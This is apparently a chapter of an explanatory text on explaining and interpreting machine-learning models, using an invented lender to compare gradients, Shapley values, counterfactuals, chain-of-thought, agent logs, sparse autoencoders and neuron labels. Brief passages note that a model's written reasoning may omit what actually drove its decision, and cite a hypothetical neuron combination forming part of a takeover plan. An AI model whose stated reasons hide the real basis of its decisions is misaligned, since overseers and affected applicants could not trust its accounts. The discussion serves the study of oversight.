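Someone with access to a network's parameters doesn't need thousands of altered copies. She can calculate directly how fast the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, which is the gradient of the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to draw saliency maps for a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They start from the observation that a complicated function looks almost straight at close range. For a photograph *I* near the original *I*₀, the score of a class *c* is roughly

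$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

so *w* contains one number for each pixel, or three for a colour photograph. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses to adjust parameters, yields all of them. The map drops the minus signs, keeps the largest of the three colour values and shows pixels with large values as bright.

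A bright pixel is one where a small change would alter the score a lot. The map does not show whether the change would raise or lower the score. It may also cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so Simonyan and colleagues had to use colour to extend the bright regions and outline whole objects. The outlines located objects correctly in just over half of the test cases in a public competition, although the network was trained without being given the objects' locations.

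Maps of single pixels tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a common alternative, Grad-CAM, which uses the activations in a late layer. These form a stack of coarse grids, each showing how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the class score is to each grid, averages that sensitivity over the grid to get a single weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a blurry heatmap of the regions that supported the class. Although Grad-CAM uses activations, it does not identify what any grid represents, so it retraces a decision without describing the network's internals in the way interpretability requires.

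A gradient can be zero even for an input that determined the model's decision. Suppose a model for loan applications adds 12 points of risk for each late payment up to the fifth and nothing after that. For an applicant with nine late payments, the gradient for late payments is zero because one more or one fewer would make no difference, yet they may be the whole reason she was refused. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) discusses a remedy called integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a chosen reference input, such as an applicant with no late payments, to the actual one, so it includes the effect of the first five.

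### Dividing up the risk

The reference input is also central to the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a cost among people who share a service. In a credit decision, the method divides the risk score among the input variables instead. Each variable's share is its attribution, a score for how much it contributed to this one decision.

Start from a baseline applicant and change her variables one at a time to those of the real applicant, noting how much the risk moves at each change. Because the order can matter, do this for every possible order and take the average. The formula for variable *i* is

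$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|N|-|T|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all variables, and *T* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*T*) is the model's output when the variables in *T* have the real applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *T* come before *i*.

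For the invented lender, the baseline is an applicant with neither high debt nor a short history, whose risk is 10. Two variables have two possible orders, and the fraction is ½ each time.

| Order of changes | Added by debt | Added by short history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then history | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 40 (from 30 to 70) |
| History, then debt | 50 (from 20 to 70) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

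The shares add up to 60, the difference between the applicant's 70 and the baseline's 10. Each factor gets half of the extra 30 points for the combination.

If the baseline applicant instead has a short history and a risk of 20, she differs from the real applicant only in debt. Debt then gets 50 and history gets 0, whichever order the features are changed in. The model and the real applicant are the same as before, and both calculations are correct. The first explains why the real applicant's risk is 70 rather than 10, the risk of an applicant with a clean file, and the second explains why it is 70 rather than 20, the risk of other applicants with short histories.

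Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made a strong argument for the Shapley value and introduced a popular implementation, SHAP. They showed that six earlier methods, including LIME, explain a decision by adding up one number per variable, and that only one way of choosing the numbers has three desirable properties. The numbers must sum to the model's output. A missing variable must get zero. And if a model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other variables are, its number must not fall. LIME's usual weights can violate these conditions, as when the fit above gave a risk of 67 for an applicant whose risk was 70. Lundberg and Lee derived weights that satisfy them, and with the clean file as baseline, the variables' numbers are 35 and 25.

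The proof takes *v* as given, so somebody still has to decide what it means for a variable to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define *v* as the model's average output over all cases that share the known values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice can assign a share to a variable that the model never uses. Suppose half of the applicants in the invented lender's records had both high debt and a short history, and half had neither. The average risk is 40. Learning that an applicant has high debt raises the expected risk to 70, because everyone in these records with high debt also has a short history. Learning of the short history first does the same. Whichever fact comes first gets 30 and the other gets 0, so each averages 15. But a model that ignored credit history, with a risk of 10 + 60*D*, would produce the same figures, and short history would still get 15.

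Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect with real data. In a model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten variables, the averaging method gave non-zero scores to the other seven, whereas comparison with a baseline gave them zero. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model relies on a variable its designers deliberately excluded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes this effect as splitting credit between correlated variables, and says it can feel unnatural when the model does not use one of them.

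The baseline method also has a problem, because it runs the model on an applicant with high debt and a long history, and if nobody like that appears in the records, the model's output is a guess. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* adds that a suitable baseline is hard to choose. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another definition, which fills in the absent variables according to cause and effect, so that changing an applicant's debt would also change whatever her debt affects. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes three versions and divides each into a local form, for one decision, and a global form, for the whole model.

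The baseline method seems the better choice for an applicant who wants to know how the model used her file, because it assigns no contribution to variables that the model ignores. A lender who reports that "debt contributed 35 points" should also say whom she is being compared with. Software often has to estimate the figure. Thirty variables that are either present or absent form more than a billion groups, so programs commonly sample some of them instead of computing the whole sum.

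### What would have changed the result

An applicant may have little use for knowing how much each factor contributed to her estimated risk. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose telling her what would have needed to be different for her to get another decision. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £30,000 and would have offered it if she earned £45,000. This explanation doesn't require describing the model's internal logic. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to succeed next time.

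A counterfactual explanation is a statement that the system returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had been different and all the rest the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The invented lender's refusal has two such explanations. The applicant's risk would be 20 without the high debt, or 30 without the short history. Both are below the limit of 40, so either change alone would reverse the decision.

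Removing the debt lowers the risk further, but each change alters one variable, so which is smaller depends on the measure. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and think that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than a single "closest" one, since some variables are easier to change than others. Our applicant might pay off a debt within a year, but a credit history lengthens only with time. Wachter and colleagues also allow several variables to change together where that is more realistic, such as a higher income combined with a change of career.

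A counterfactual describes the model and need not be true of the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts someone because he is a Capricorn. It may be true that she would not have trusted him otherwise, even though star signs have no effect on honesty. Similarly, a lender's model might approve an applicant once she moved to another postcode, even if the move did not improve her ability to repay. The counterfactual also doesn't show how far she was over the limit, and it holds only for the current model. If the lender retrains the model, she may be refused even after paying off her debt.

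The results for this one refusal can now stand side by side.

| Question about the refusal | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the risk change with each variable, starting from her file? (gradient) | 50 | 40 |
| What are the parameters of a simple model fitted around her case? (LIME, with the weights above) | 40 | 30 |
| What raised her risk above that of someone with a clean file? (Shapley) | 35 | 25 |
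| What raised it above that of someone who also has a short history? (Shapley) | 50 | 0 |
| What does each fact reveal about her risk, given the lender's past applicants? (Shapley, by averages) | 15 | 15 |
| What would her risk be without it? (counterfactual) | 20, approved | 30, approved |

Short history gets a score of 0 in one row, but another row shows that she would have got the loan without it. Both rows are correct. A decision can be retraced correctly in several ways, and the results conflict only if a reader takes them as answers to the same question. A lender that doesn't want to draw attention to a variable can therefore pick the row in which it looks harmless.

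### Reasons in a language model's own words

Each row of that table could be written as a sentence, which would be only as reliable as the calculation behind it. Language models produce reasons without any such calculation. Many now write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Given a loan application and the bank's lending policy, such a model might write that high debt adds 20, a short history adds 10 and the two together add a further 30, which brings the starting 10 to 70, so the bank should refuse the loan.

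This looks much like MYCIN's trace, and it is connected to the decision because the text the model is working from when it writes "refuse" includes the figure of 70. A reader can spot an arithmetic mistake in an earlier line, and that mistake may well be the cause of a wrong answer.

MYCIN printed the rules it had executed, but a chain of thought is itself an output of the model. It contains the words the model wrote before its answer, but not the calculation that selected each word or anything in the application that influenced the answer without being mentioned. The applicant's address might have made the model more likely to refuse, for example, even if it wrote the same arithmetic. Nobody can rule this out by reading the chain of thought, but researchers can test for it by editing the chain of thought or the application and seeing whether the answer changes.

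Users may not see the original text either. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed only a summary of the chain of thought. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, displayed its chain of thought in full. Anthropic did the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but for the Claude 4 models that May it used a smaller model to condense the longer passages. A summary is easier to read, but steps can also be lost in the summarizing. A bank that wants to retrace decisions later needs to find out whether it is storing the full text or a summary.

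An explanation that the user requests afterwards has a weaker connection to the decision. When an applicant asks why the model recommended refusal, the model generates a plausible answer, but that text cannot have influenced the earlier decision. A different model given the same conversation would probably offer similar reasons, even though it had no part in the decision. Some services also remove the earlier chain of thought before the next turn, so the model explains its answer without the reasoning it wrote at the time. In the terms of ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft, the reply may be a justification for the refusal without being its rationale.

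Holzinger and colleagues point out that human experts cannot always explain their decisions either, because they draw on so many different sources of information. A loan officer's account of last month's refusal is partly a reconstruction. But the bank can repeat a language model's decision under changed conditions, which it can't do with a loan officer's. It can delete the sentence about debt from the application and run the model again. Since software usually picks each word with some randomness, one run proves little. If the model recommended refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 3 of 20 without it, the bank would have good evidence that the sentence mattered, whatever reasons the model gave.

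### Logs of an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a payment system. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A bank's agent might look up an applicant's credit file, check her employer in a public register, run the bank's lending formula and send a refusal letter. An action log lists these actions in order, usually with the time, the tool, the request and the result.

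People can use such a log to answer questions that they couldn't answer with any of the methods above. Suppose it shows that the agent searched for the applicant by name, found two people and opened the wrong file. An attribution would still assign 35 points to debt. That figure would be correct for the formula and the input, but the debt would be somebody else's. For a person like OQ, who suspected false entries, it makes sense to check the log first.

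The log does not show why the agent chose that file. MYCIN's history tree recorded the rules that failed as well as those that succeeded, but an agent's log usually has no entry for actions the model might have taken and didn't. The log records each call to the model as a single step, with the input and output text, so what happened in between is as hard to follow as in any other neural network. The log may also omit events outside the tools it covers. If the agent writes and runs a program, the log may record only the command, not what the program then did.

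Engineers choose what a log will contain before anything goes wrong. In 2025, OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, was drafting common formats for agents, with standard entries for model calls and tool use. The drafts omit the text of prompts and answers by default, partly because it may contain personal data. With the default settings, a bank could tell that its agent consulted a credit file at 10.42 and sent a refusal a minute later, but not what the agent had read in the file. To repeat the decision with one fact changed, the bank would also need the exact version of the model, its settings and every tool result as the agent received it, because a register or web page may have changed since then.

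## Describing what is inside a model

Anyone who wants to know what happened within one step of an agent's log has to describe the network itself. By Gilpin and colleagues' definition, the description must be simple and in words the reader understands. The invented lender's formula, risk = 10 + 20*D* + 10*S* + 30*DS*, is short, but a reader can't learn anything about lending from it unless she knows that *D* stands for high debt and *S* for a short credit history. A glossary with a plain English name for each of a network's million features would use words she understands, but it would be too long for anyone to hold in mind.

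### Models that fit in a person's head

Two of Lipton's levels of transparency can serve as tests of these conditions. He calls a model simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input variable, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. The lender's formula passes both tests once the reader knows what the letters stand for.

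No type of model is automatically interpretable. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree, a long list of rules or a linear model with thousands of input variables may be harder to follow than a small neural network. A decision tree leads to a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. If every applicant answers 20 questions, the tree can have more than a million endings. An applicant could follow her own path in a few minutes, but nobody could go through the whole tree.

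Decomposability fails in less obvious ways. A lender might buy an anonymous score from a data broker and feed it into a formula of three terms. The formula would be easy to calculate, but the lender could not say what one of its terms meant. Even a named variable can mislead, as in Lipton's example of vaccination in a model of flu risk. Its parameter may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weakened immune system, since people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

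The usual readable models are rule lists, small trees and additive models. A rule list puts conditions in order, and the first one a case meets decides the outcome. The invented lender needs only one rule, which is to refuse applicants with both high debt and a short history and approve everyone else. A tree would ask about debt and then, only if debt is high, about history. Both reproduce every decision but leave out the estimated risks, so a reader could not tell that an applicant with high debt alone, whose estimated risk is 30, is closer to the limit of 40 than one with a clean file.

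An additive model keeps the estimates. It has the form

$$\text{risk} = a_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

where each *f* is a curve for one input variable. The curve for income might fall steeply at first and then flatten out. To get a prediction, the reader finds the applicant's value on each curve and adds up the results. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because each variable has its own curve, an expert can check them one at a time, which is how doctors noticed that a hospital's model treated asthma as a protection against dying of pneumonia.

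Like LIME's linear models, additive models cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of features. Fitting an additive model to the invented lender's four possible applicants, weighted equally, gives 2.5 + 35*D* + 25*S*, which compares with the lender's own formula as follows.

| Applicant | Lender's formula | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | 2.5 |
| Short history only | 20 | 27.5 |
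| High debt only | 30 | 37.5 |
| Both | 70 | 62.5 |

All four decisions are correct, since only the last applicant exceeds 40, but every estimate is off by 7.5 points. The analyst can fix this by adding a term for the pair, which she can draw as a coloured grid if both variables are numbers. But thirty input variables form 435 pairs, so she has to choose a few to keep the model readable.

Large neural networks fail both of Lipton's tests, but their designers can bring them closer to passing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, lists several ways to build networks that are easier to understand, including one that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried in November 2025. They trained small language models while forcing nearly all the parameters to zero, so that each unit received numbers from only a few others. For a given task, they then looked for the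 smallest set of units that could still perform it with every other unit held at its average activation.

One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. In the resulting circuit, which is simple enough for a person to hold in mind, one unit is active for any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that did the tasks equally well. But a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of the same ability, so the method does not yet produce readable versions of commercial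 systems.

### Names for neurons and directions

The quotation-mark circuit is also easy to read because programmers already have words for what its parts do. Researchers usually call a network's units neurons, and have found many they could name. Barez and colleagues recount that people inspecting language networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotations, brackets and line length. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

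Inspection by hand is slow, and the name depends on what occurs to the inspector. Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a measurement in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled more than 60,000 pictures in which people had marked where each of about 1,200 concepts appeared, among them objects, materials, textures and colours. They ran every picture through an image network and, for each neuron, marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its range of values over the whole collection. Then they measured how well those places overlapped with each concept:

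$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

*M* is the area where neuron *k* is strongly active, *L* is the area that people marked as concept *c*, and the sums run over all pictures. The neuron is labeled with the highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

That threshold is low. A neuron can get the name "lamp" even when the area it shares with lamps is only 4% of the area the two cover together, so it may miss many lamps and respond to other things. The name also has to come from the list. If a neuron responded to pointed shapes and the list contained cats and cars but no shapes, the best available name would be wrong.

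Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons are the right units to label with concepts. They replaced a layer's neurons with random combinations of those neurons, which contain the same information, and far fewer of the combinations matched a concept. Concepts therefore line up with individual neurons more often than they would by chance.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduces testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in which the user chooses a concept and then looks for it in the network. For example, the user can test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras.

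1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear model to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction that leads most directly from the random side to the striped side is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along *v*.
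5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

In symbols, the fourth step calculates

$$S(x) = \nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr) \cdot v$$

where *f*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations for picture *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score.

The third step will produce a direction for any set of pictures, including a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many random sets and discard the concept if its scores do not differ reliably from chance. They tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, the score was high for a sign that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the network did tend to grade mild cases too high. A doctor can understand and dispute such a finding without knowing about activations. However, TCAV can only find concepts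 that somebody thought to test.

### Why a single neuron can resist a name

InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, has a neuron that is active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things polysemantic. Their main explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as directions in the space of neuron activations.

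Three concepts in two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose a layer in a lender's network has two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and represents high debt, late payments and a short history by three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_{\text{debt}} = (1,\ 0), \quad w_{\text{late}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_{\text{short}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

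When several concepts are active, their directions add up. We can test for one concept by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the two products. A positive result means the concept is present.

| Active concepts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Debt reading | Late-payment reading | Short-history reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
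| Late payments | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Short history | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Debt and late payments | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 changes with all three concepts, so an analyst who looked only at that neuron could not tell late payments from a short history when its value was −0.5. Reading along the three directions identifies any single concept and any pair of equal strength. In an unequal pair, the weaker concept goes undetected if it is less than half as strong as the other. When all three are present at once, they cancel out, and the layer looks as it would for an applicant with none of these problems.

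The arrangement is worthwhile if the concepts are rare. If each one occurs independently in 1% of files, all three coincide in only one file in a million, while the network can represent a third concept that would otherwise not fit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in very small networks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, one of these networks had 30 neurons for 400 features. When all the features mattered all the time, the network gave one neuron to each of 30 features and never learned the others. It began to represent more features only as they became rarer. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere with one another much less than three directions in two neurons do.

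### Finding directions nobody chose

In the example the directions are known in advance. An analyst with a real network has only the activations, so she can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a few active features out of a large set. For a layer's activations *h*, it calculates

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here *f* is the list of feature strengths, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and *ĥ* is the attempt to rebuild *h* from the features. Each column of *W*<sub>d</sub> is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

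$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once or using them strongly. The analyst chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description. An autoencoder with three features might recover the three directions in the lender's layer. It could not detect that the applicant with all three problems has them, because her two activations are zero and the information is lost.

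In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small language model with 512 neurons. Their main example produced 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. A person rated samples of the neurons and features from 0 to 14 for how understandable they were. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on the image network with the cat-and-car neuron and split some of its polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to name.

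A feature's name is at first only a guess based on the inputs that activate it most. Researchers can test the guess by changing the feature and watching the output. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified one associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even when the question had nothing to do with it, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026). The activation therefore influenced what the model wrote about the bridge and did not merely accompany the topic, though the feature may also represent other things.

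The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on how it was trained. Barez and colleagues list features that are never active, duplicates, features that split into several, and features that change when training restarts with a different random seed. Two analysts can therefore get different features from the same model, and neither can claim to have found the ones the network itself uses. The features are also incomplete. Those from Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

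Some concepts may not have a single direction. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes days of the week and months of the year as loops among a network's activations, and years in history as a curve. A sparse autoencoder could cover the loop of days with a few separate features, but a reader who saw only their names would miss that Sunday is next to Monday.

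### Labels written and scored by another model

People cannot label millions of features by hand, so they have language models do it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), using neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation at each word, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. In a separate run, GPT-4 used the description to predict the neuron's activations on new passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means the description was useless.

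Most descriptions scored poorly. Only 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variance. That figure comes from a set of passages that included those that activated the neuron most. On randomly chosen passages, the share fell to 0.2%. A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 failed to find the meaning or to predict the neuron's activity from a good description.

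An unscored label is much less useful than a scored one. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, lists two unscored labels for the first neuron of GPT-2 Small. One labelling model described the neuron as responding to personal names or locations, while a later one mentioned a specific basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals. For a sparse-autoencoder feature from the same network, two labelling models on Neuronpedia both labelled the feature as concerning neurons and their activity. This agreement is a good sign, although two models given the same examples could make the same mistake.

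### The dispute over single neurons

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who helped describe the cat-and-car neuron in early research at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, withdrew his earlier interpretation of it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers can study them directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. He says that when he finally looked for what the cat and car pictures had in common, he saw that both contained a V shape. The Hindustan Times adds that the neuron is also active for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

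Cammarata blames poor tools and faulty network designs for much of the apparent disorder. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he judged 99–100% of that layer easy to interpret. He explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In another example, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron seemed to respond to the letters "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to Bengali. The addresses and the Bengali turned out to be "pr" words when decoded and translated.

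The share of neurons counted as interpretable depends heavily on the definition. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, compared with the 1.7% that the OpenAI project could interpret in 2023. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the 1.7% were neurons whose written descriptions predicted their activations well, which is a different requirement from having one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range, so a neuron with unrelated meanings at its two ends could count as two poles with one main job each. Mowshowitz calls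 the work a real contribution but says that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata also warns that the share changes with how weak activations are treated and what counts as one thing.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Each link in the chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" is reasonable, but if a chain of associations can count as one meaning, few neurons would fail the definition.

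Nanda also says that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Nobody would suspect either neuron from its name, and a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Chris Olah of Anthropic, who worked with Cammarata on the original circuits, has similarly warned that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

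*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November with Cammarata as a co-author, supplied some of the evidence that Cammarata's essay lacked. The team tested neurons in another Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one part of the model on each run, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This part of the model therefore relies mostly on strong activations, which are also the ones with the clearest meanings. The team then had AI agents run experiments on a neuron and write a description of it. A separate judge model used the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. When the team switched a neuron off and substituted the judge's predicted activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.

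These tests are better than counting meanings because a description either predicts the activation or doesn't. But random text is an easy comparison. The description "boats" would pass even if the neuron responded only to shipwrecks, unless the test included passages about other boats. The 73% also applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions that a short description can cover, which is more modest than the claim in Cammarata's title.

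Two other groups provided independent support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions using neurons can be as sparse as those using sparse-autoencoder features, which weakens one reason for training a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

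Whether a neuron has one meaning depends partly on whether its label describes what activates it or what effects it has, and a good label would make clear which. The evidence favours Cammarata on the practical question, because single neurons now look much more useful for describing a model than most researchers assumed in 2023. But it doesn't answer Nanda's objection, because somebody who has named 98% of a network's neurons still doesn't know what the rest do, or what the named ones do in combination.

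### Concepts without a word

All of these labels are in human words, which may not fit what the network represents. One response is to get the words from the model. In July 2026, Gurnee and co-authors studied internal representations that a model can put into words. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to translate each neuron's contribution into words. A model's vocabulary is much larger than the list of concepts in *Network Dissection*, and no researcher has to guess the concept in advance. But such a description would omit any representation that the model cannot verbalise. A model's reports about itself also need the same tests as any other label, and the survey by Barez and colleagues includes procedures for validating them.

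Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly, and both sides need new ones. A useful new word has to be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative. If the lender's network had a pattern for borrowers who pay late every December and catch up by March, "late payer" would be too vague, and a list of 4,000 activations would be too detailed to use in conversation.

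Researchers tested this idea on a language model by adding a new word to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent that word. One new word made the model follow instructions about the length of its answers, and another made its answers more varied. In both cases, people taught the model a concept they already had. Teaching people a concept that only the model has is harder to demonstrate, because researchers must first find the concept and then show that a person has learned it.

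Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. The researchers compared the sequences of moves AlphaZero rated highest with worse ones it had evaluated, and searched its activations for directions that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of the concept it represented. They also dropped directions already reflected in the games of strong human players.

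Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built around the concepts, studied those puzzles along with the moves AlphaZero preferred, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The share of puzzles they got right changed as follows.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All the grandmasters improved, although each had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, and the smallest gain was one puzzle. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without being given a name for any concept. A beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same positions.

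## Whether either can be had without the other

The invented lender's formula serves both purposes because anyone who can read it can also apply it to an applicant's file. Other systems serve only one, and some serve neither even though nothing about them is secret. Four invented systems can help test whether either purpose can be served without the other.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a card company protects its customers' privacy by renaming its input variables V1 to V28. Its model multiplies each variable by a fixed weight, adds up the results and blocks any payment that scores above 5. An analyst can retrace every decision by hand. She might find that a blocked payment scored 7.4, that V14 contributed 6.1 of this, and that the payment would have gone through without it. But she doesn't know what the model bases its decisions on, because she can't tell whether V14 stands for the amount,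 the country or the time of day. The model is explainable to her but not interpretable. It is hardly explainable to the cardholder, who can't use the fact that V14 was too high. Unless each variable combines several facts, the company could solve both problems by publishing the variables' real names, without changing the weights.

Suppose a bank stores every multiplication and addition that its neural network performs on a loan application. A computer can use this record to reproduce the decision exactly, but a line such as 0.31 × −1.7 would mean nothing to a loan officer. Explainability also requires that a user be able to follow the steps, so the record alone provides neither explainability nor interpretability.

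A decision tree with a million endings gives each applicant a short path to follow but has no simple description. Rudin describes a similar model for credit, made of hundreds of combinations of conditions, and an applicant who meets any one combination is refused. If she has a recent late payment and a high percentage of delinquent accounts, for example, the lender can give her that reason, and it is decisive whatever else is in her file. Each refusal is highly explainable, but the model as a whole is not interpretable, even though every word in it is plain. A short summary such as "mostly refuses people in arrears" would be wrong about some applicants.

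Rudin's model is less convenient for explaining an approval or telling a refused applicant what to change. An applicant gets the loan only if none of the hundreds of combinations applies to her, so retracing an approval means checking them all. Rudin avoids this by assuming that a lender has to justify only refusals. A refused applicant may meet several combinations at once, and then fixing the one she was told about would not get her the loan.

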